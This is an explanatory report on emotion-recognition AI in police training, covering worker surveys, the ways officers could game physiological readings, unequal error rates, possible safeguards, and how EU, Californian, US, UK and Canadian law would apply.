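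Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, analysed written answers from 395 American adults. About 32 per cent saw no benefit to themselves from emotion AI at work, even though earlier questions had described potentially helpful uses. Only 7.6 per cent said they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the system, and 3.5 per cent said they would refuse it, for example by quitting. The questions were open-ended, so the percentages show how many people thought to mention each response. The number who would actually do so could be much higher or lower. The sample deliberately included extra people from marginalised groups, and most respondents were imagining the technology.

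Trying to get a good assessment from a system can also be distracting. An officer who is thinking about his own pulse has less attention for the person he is dealing with. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that workers expected the anxiety and distraction to make them perform worse.

Some scores would be fairly easy to manipulate. Suppose a system flags any skin conductance level above 1.5 times the baseline. An officer with a resting level of 4 µS would normally be flagged above 6 µS. If he raises his baseline to 5 µS by doing difficult sums in his head during the baseline recording, his limit becomes 7.5 µS. If the software measures facial activity relative to expressions he posed earlier, he can lower his later scores by exaggerating those poses. Slow breathing can improve his heart-rate variability score even if his decisions are no better.

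The best reply is that appearing calm is part of the job. Prégent argues that a clinician who hides fear to comfort a patient is showing care, not deceiving the patient. An officer who hides his alarm from a frightened man is doing much the same. But this is a reason to train the officer's voice, posture and choice of words, which the man can perceive, whereas the man gains nothing if the officer has manipulated his own baseline.

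Officers who are struggling may have the most reason to hide their emotions. A worker with a diagnosed mental health condition, quoted in The Conversation, feared that an employer would use emotion AI to decide they were no longer a good fit and dismiss them. A police officer with the same fear might hide distress in a debrief or put off counselling. This risk is plausible but not established, because none of these studies measured whether monitored officers avoid help. However, one respondent in the survey by Corvite and colleagues thought that monitoring might give people access to stigmatised care without their having to come forward. A private message could offer an officer this care without telling a supervisor.

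### From unequal errors to unequal careers

A small difference in error rates between groups can have a large effect when an agency uses a test repeatedly. There is some evidence that bodily signals and sensor quality differ between groups, although nobody has measured the effect on police scores. In a hypothetical example, a specialist unit accepts only officers with no red flags in six sessions. The software wrongly flags 5 per cent of sessions in one group and 10 per cent in another. If the errors are independent, 74 per cent of the first group remain eligible (0.95⁶), but only 53 per cent of the second (0.90⁶).

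Errors with a lasting cause, such as medication or weak sweat-gland responses, would keep affecting the same officers. The gap between the groups might then be smaller, but retesting would not help the officers the system had wrongly failed.

The German prototype's gesture ratings vary with the officer's gender and the citizen's demographic characteristics. If people found crossed arms more hostile in a woman, a female officer would get a worse rating than a man for the same gesture. This could be useful for her to know, because she will meet people who react that way, but using it to grade her would penalise her for their prejudice.

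Defenders of emotion AI can reply that instructors are biased too, and that it is easier to test software on thousands of recordings than to test a sergeant. Some respondents in the survey hoped that emotion AI would reduce bias at work, although 15.9 per cent worried that employers would use it in ways that disadvantaged marginalised groups. The defenders' argument is sound if the testing is independent and the agency acts on the results. But a sergeant would still interpret the flags, so the software's bias could add to the sergeant's own. Having a second instructor score the video without knowing the first score would address subjective grading more directly.

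### What four safeguards can do

Agencies could show the readings only to the trainee, delete them soon after the session, allow officers to opt out, or have a person review every result. Each safeguard addresses some objections better than others.

| Objection | Only the trainee sees the data | Deletion | Opt-out | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to consent | Lowers the stakes | Little effect | Works if refusal costs nothing | Little effect |
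| Loss of privacy | Largely answers it | Limits later reuse | Protects those who refuse | Lets another person see the data |
| The wrong emotional standard | Prevents official grading by it | Little effect | Protects those who refuse | Helps if the reviewer grades conduct |
| Gaming and hidden distress | Removes most of the incentive | Helps if officers trust it | Protects those who refuse | May catch some gaming |
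| Unequal errors | Keeps them out of career decisions | Prevents use in later decisions | May leave some groups with less coaching | May correct errors or add bias |

Some of these safeguards conflict. Deleting readings stops a supervisor from looking them up before a promotion, but it also removes the data an officer would need to contest a flag. This conflict mostly disappears if only the officer sees the readings and nobody grades them, because there is then no decision to contest.

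An opt-out can reveal who has used it. If one recruit in a class of thirty refuses a wristband, everyone will notice. The agency could give all recruits the same equipment and let each choose privately whether it records.

If only trainees could see their data, instructors would lose the live display, which is one of the attractions of these systems. An officer could still choose to mention a spike during the debrief and explain what he thinks caused it. But if instructors began to expect this, the original problem with consent would return.

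An instructor who reviews a video after seeing a red flag may look for signs of anger in it, so he should score the officer's conduct before he sees the readings. Nierula and colleagues call for tools that let people see and adjust the rules behind an interpretation. Such tools would help an instructor question a flag, but they would not give him the right to see the officer's feelings.

### If the readings were always right

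Prégent asks what would be wrong with an "ideal" system that reliably inferred people's feelings in real time. Such a system would eliminate false alarms and unequal error rates, and manipulating the baseline would no longer work.

Greater accuracy would make the privacy problem worse, because an accurate reading reveals more than a poor one. *From knowing too little to knowing too much* argues that solving the first problem in its title would inadvertently create the second. Corvite and colleagues add that greater accuracy could increase emotional labour. If officers could no longer fool the sensor, they might try to change what they actually felt. Recruits would still find it hard to refuse assessment, and people would still disagree about which feelings were right.

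Assessments could be unfair even if the system read emotions perfectly. If a scenario includes racist abuse, a Black officer may be angrier than his white colleagues, and an agency that rewarded calm would mark him down for it.

Prégent argues more broadly that apologies, reassurance and politeness work partly because other people cannot see exactly what we feel. An officer who has wrongly accused someone may still be irritated when he apologises, yet mean to treat the person better. If a display showed his irritation, the person might reject a sincere apology. Critics might reply that social norms would adapt, as they have to other technologies. Prégent answers that people would still lose the valuable ability to commit themselves to an attitude before their feelings match it.

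This is persuasive for ordinary life, but Prégent accepts that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have independent standards and accountability. Police training might be one. The hardest case for the objectors is an officer who enjoys frightening people but behaves well whenever an instructor is watching. Grading his conduct in training would miss this. A perfect emotion reader could reveal it, but no existing system could do so reliably. The agency would have good reason to want to know, but it would still have to decide how to treat him fairly when he had not yet mistreated anyone.

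## What the law allows

An agency that wants to score officers' emotions has much less freedom in the European Union than in most of the United States. The EU bans most AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, and California will ban employers from using such systems starting in January 2027. Elsewhere, agencies mostly have to apply general privacy, disability and discrimination laws, which rarely mention the signals these systems use.

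### The EU ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to vendors as well as agencies and has no exception for the police. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

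The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education, and partly by doubts about the science. Recital 44 lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading an emotion from a face. The ban applies even to a perfectly accurate system, so a vendor would still need a medical or safety reason to sell one to a police academy.

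The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

As the Commission interprets it, the ban probably covers a police academy both as a workplace and as an education institution. A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people do tasks assigned by their employer, whether they are employees, trainees or volunteers. The ban also protects job applicants and people on probation. Education institutions include vocational schools and continuing training, and typically award certificates. An agency would therefore gain little by arguing that its recruits are only students or only workers.

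The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. For therapeutic uses, the medical exception covers only devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The safety exception protects life and health, but not property. Under either exception, the employer must show an objective need that less intrusive means cannot meet. The guidelines state that "general monitoring of stress levels at the workplace is not permitted" on health or safety grounds, and also rule out systems for detecting burnout or depression.

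A police agency would struggle to show that it needs emotion readings for de-escalation training. It could argue that better training protects life, which is a serious aim, but no trial has found that the readings improve the training. The agency would have a better case for a system that pauses a live-fire exercise when an officer seems to panic. The guidelines allow a similar use for people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but do not let the employer use the same data to assess their performance.

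### Heartbeats as biometric data

The ban covers only the inference of emotions from biometric data. The guidelines include behavioural biometrics "ranging from signatures, gait, voice, and keystrokes through to eye tracking and heartbeats", as well as recordings of brain and heart activity. They do not mention skin conductance or facial EMG, but both fit the Act's definition, which covers data about a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics".

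In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum points out a possible weakness in this reading. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this requirement, but Recital 14 says the definition should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's. If a court applied the requirement anyway, the ban might not cover a wristband whose data could not identify the officer wearing it. The Commission's broader reading fits the AI Act's wording better.

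### Training and research

One example in the guidelines that matters for police training is a call centre that uses emotion recognition only for its employees' personal training. The Commission considers such systems "allowed if the results are not shared with HR responsible persons". The results must also not affect the trainee's assessment, promotion or work relationship in general.

The other example is even closer to a de-escalation scenario. An educational institution may use emotion recognition in role-play, for instance to train actors or teachers, if the results "cannot impact the evaluation or certification of the person being trained".

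These examples help agencies, but their legal basis is weak. Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for training. A court could decide that the Commission has added an exception the legislature did not enact.

It is also uncertain which research the Act allows. Article 2 exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The German team's laboratory experiments with volunteers clearly fall within these exemptions. A study that recorded recruits during compulsory training, with their instructors watching the display, would be much harder to classify. Europe's data-protection authorities had recommended allowing emotion recognition for "health or research purposes", but the ban's exceptions do not mention research.

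### High-risk duties from December 2027

The Act normally classes emotion recognition as high-risk where it does not ban it. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database among the resulting duties. Developers must document how the system works and test its accuracy. An agency that uses such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

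These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the ban itself. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported in July that the Commission would begin enforcing the Act's prohibitions in August.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply the high-risk label broadly. The label would cover a smart watch that infers its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the result. Adding a human reviewer would not change a system's classification.

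A system can also be high-risk without inferring an emotion. In the draft, this category includes systems that use heart rate or muscle movement to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, and systems that assess training if the result affects promotion or continued employment. In education, the draft treats a system as high-risk if it contributes to a final grade (summative evaluation). A system that only gives feedback during learning (formative evaluation) is not high-risk on educational grounds, but it would still be high-risk if it inferred emotions.

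### Data protection and the Budapest Bank decision

The GDPR already applies to these recordings, whether or not the software uses AI. It applies instead of the separate EU directive on police investigations because a police agency is normally acting as an employer when it trains its staff. The agency needs a legal basis for collecting the data, and consent is usually a poor one because officers may not feel free to refuse. If the recordings reveal something about an officer's health, the agency must also meet the stricter conditions for health data.

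An agency will usually have to assess the privacy risks before it starts collecting readings. If it collected them for coaching, it cannot simply reuse them in a disciplinary case. Officers can ask for copies of their data.

The Budapest Bank decision of 2022 shows that a regulator can act against emotion recognition under the GDPR alone. The bank used AI to analyse recorded customer-service calls, including the emotions of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data-protection authority found that this broke several GDPR principles and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It said that the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints.

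The regulator treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. An agency could therefore still break the GDPR even if a narrow definition of "biometric" put its wristbands outside the AI Act. The decision is only a partial guide for police, because public authorities performing their official tasks cannot rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that private companies often use.

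### California's AB 1883

California's legislature passed AB 1883 at the end of August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The bill specifies no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool with AI on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data. "Employer" includes cities, counties and all other state and local government bodies, so the ban covers police departments. A surveillance tool is almost any device that collects data about employees without a person directly observing them, so a simulator with a chest strap would count.

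Unlike the EU ban, AB 1883 applies even if the data is not biometric. But it protects only employees, so it would cover a recruit on a department's payroll but might not cover one who pays for his own place at a college-run academy.

The act defines neural data as information from "measuring the activity of an employee's central or peripheral nervous system", but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". The exclusion probably applies to skin conductance. The sympathetic nerves that make people sweat are part of the peripheral system, but a wristband measures the skin, and an analyst infers nerve activity from that. Facial EMG is harder to classify, because the electrodes record muscles, but each pulse closely follows a nerve signal. The brain recordings in the German prototype would clearly count as neural data.

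The safety clause is badly drafted. It lets an employer use a surveillance tool for safety, "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned uses. This could mean that employers may infer emotions for safety, or only that they may use other surveillance tools for safety. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* adopts the narrower reading. Under the broader reading, a police agency could avoid most of the ban by describing almost any training as a safety measure.

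The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If each recruit's session counted separately, an agency that trained 40 recruits for six sessions each could face penalties of up to $120,000.

### Biofeedback, a dashboard and a graded score

Here is how the EU and California bans would probably apply to different training systems:

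| System | EU ban | California ban |
|---|---|---|
| Biofeedback that shows an officer only his heart rhythm | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Private biofeedback with an AI emotion label | Allowed on the Commission's reading | Probably applies |
| Instructor's stress dashboard | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Graded emotion score from AI | Applies | Applies |

Heart-rhythm biofeedback is the easiest to defend because it does not need to infer an emotion. The game that Michela and colleagues tested rewards officers for raising their heart-rate variability, whatever they are feeling. If a developer added AI that labelled the officer "anxious", the EU's high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, even if only the officer saw the label. California has no exception for private training. An agency there could argue that the officer, not the employer, uses the tool, but removing the label would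 be safer.

A stress dashboard is harder to classify because neither law states whether stress or arousal counts as an emotion when the system doesn't name a specific emotion. The AI Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and a vendor could argue that arousal is also a physical state, since exertion alone can cause it.

The European Commission seems to disagree. Its 2025 guidelines prohibit exam software from detecting "emotional arousal and anxiousness". They also deny stress monitoring a safety exception, which would be unnecessary if the ban didn't cover stress. A display of beats per minute is therefore legally safer than one that converts the same data into "high stress", even though an instructor may draw the same conclusion from both.

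The AI Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. An alert based on a limit that an engineer has fixed at 1.5 times the baseline may therefore not involve AI, whereas a classifier that has learned from labelled recordings does. California's definition of AI similarly depends on whether the system infers how to produce its output.

If the dashboard infers emotions, an EU agency's best argument is that the scenario is a role-play. The agency would then have to keep the readings from affecting anyone's evaluation, which is difficult if the instructor who watches the dashboard also decides who passes. It could have another instructor grade without access to the readings, and delete the data after the debrief. Long-term stress profiles, like those MILO offers, would be much harder to justify.

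A graded emotion score is the clearest violation. Having a commander confirm each grade would not make it legal, because the EU and California laws both prohibit the inference of emotion itself. Even if a vendor convinced a court that the score measures only bodily arousal, an EU agency that used it to evaluate officers would still have to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

Two other questions remain open in the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, as a shooting simulator might. It also notes that Article 5(1)(f) mentions emotions but not intentions. Software that predicts an officer is about to draw his gun might therefore fall outside the ban, unless it first infers that he is afraid or angry.

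### Other American laws

In the rest of the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act may be the most important constraint. A police agency may require a serving officer to have a medical examination only if the examination is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The agency cannot require an applicant to have one before making a job offer.

Whether a sensor session is a medical examination depends on several factors listed in guidance that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 2000, including whether the test measures how someone performs a task or how their body responds to it. Under that guidance, a fitness test is not normally medical, but it may become so if the employer measures heart rate or blood pressure. An agency could argue that its sensor sessions are not medical because polygraph examinations, which record similar signals, are generally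 not medical under the same guidance. Its case would be weaker if it used the readings to look for anxiety disorders or post-traumatic stress.

If the readings are medical, the agency must keep them in confidential files, separate from ordinary personnel records. A display that the whole training team can see would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The act also restricts tests that screen out people with disabilities, unless the tests are job-related and necessary. An officer who failed because of an anxiety disorder could therefore challenge the score even if the session was not a medical examination.

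State biometric laws offer limited protection. The best known, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but doesn't list heart rhythm or sweating. It also exempts state and local government and contractors working for them, so it would not normally protect an officer in a police simulator. The Texas law covers a similar list and applies to people who collect the data for a commercial purpose.

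The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 exempts public employers. It also covers only devices used to judge honesty, so a private employer's system that reports frustration would fall outside it. Some states give police officers protection that the federal act does not. California, for example, does not let an agency compel an officer to take a lie-detector test. An agency there could violate that rule if it used a simulator's readings to decide whether an officer had lied in a debrief.

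### The UK and Canada

Neither the UK nor Canada has a ban like the EU's. The main constraints in the UK are the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, which require an agency to show that its data collection is necessary and fair. In 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces these laws, warned organisations about emotion analysis and said it had yet to see a system that met data-protection requirements.

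In 2024, the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company had not shown why it could not use something less intrusive, such as identity cards, and employees had no clear way to opt out. A police agency that made sensors compulsory in training would probably also have to show why an instructor's observations were not enough. The Equality Act 2010 also protects officers from unjustified disadvantage because of a disability.

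Canada's rules vary by police force. The federal Privacy Act covers the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and allows it to collect personal information only if it relates directly to the force's programmes or activities. Provincial laws cover most other forces, but Ontario's excludes many employment records, which could leave training data with little protection. A federal AI bill that would have added duties for some private-sector systems died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

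Officers may also have a constitutional argument against compulsory recording of their bodily signals. In 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects teachers in Ontario's public schools from unreasonable searches by their employer. Police officers also work for public bodies, so they could argue that the recording is a search. The courts would then have to decide how much privacy an officer can reasonably expect during training.
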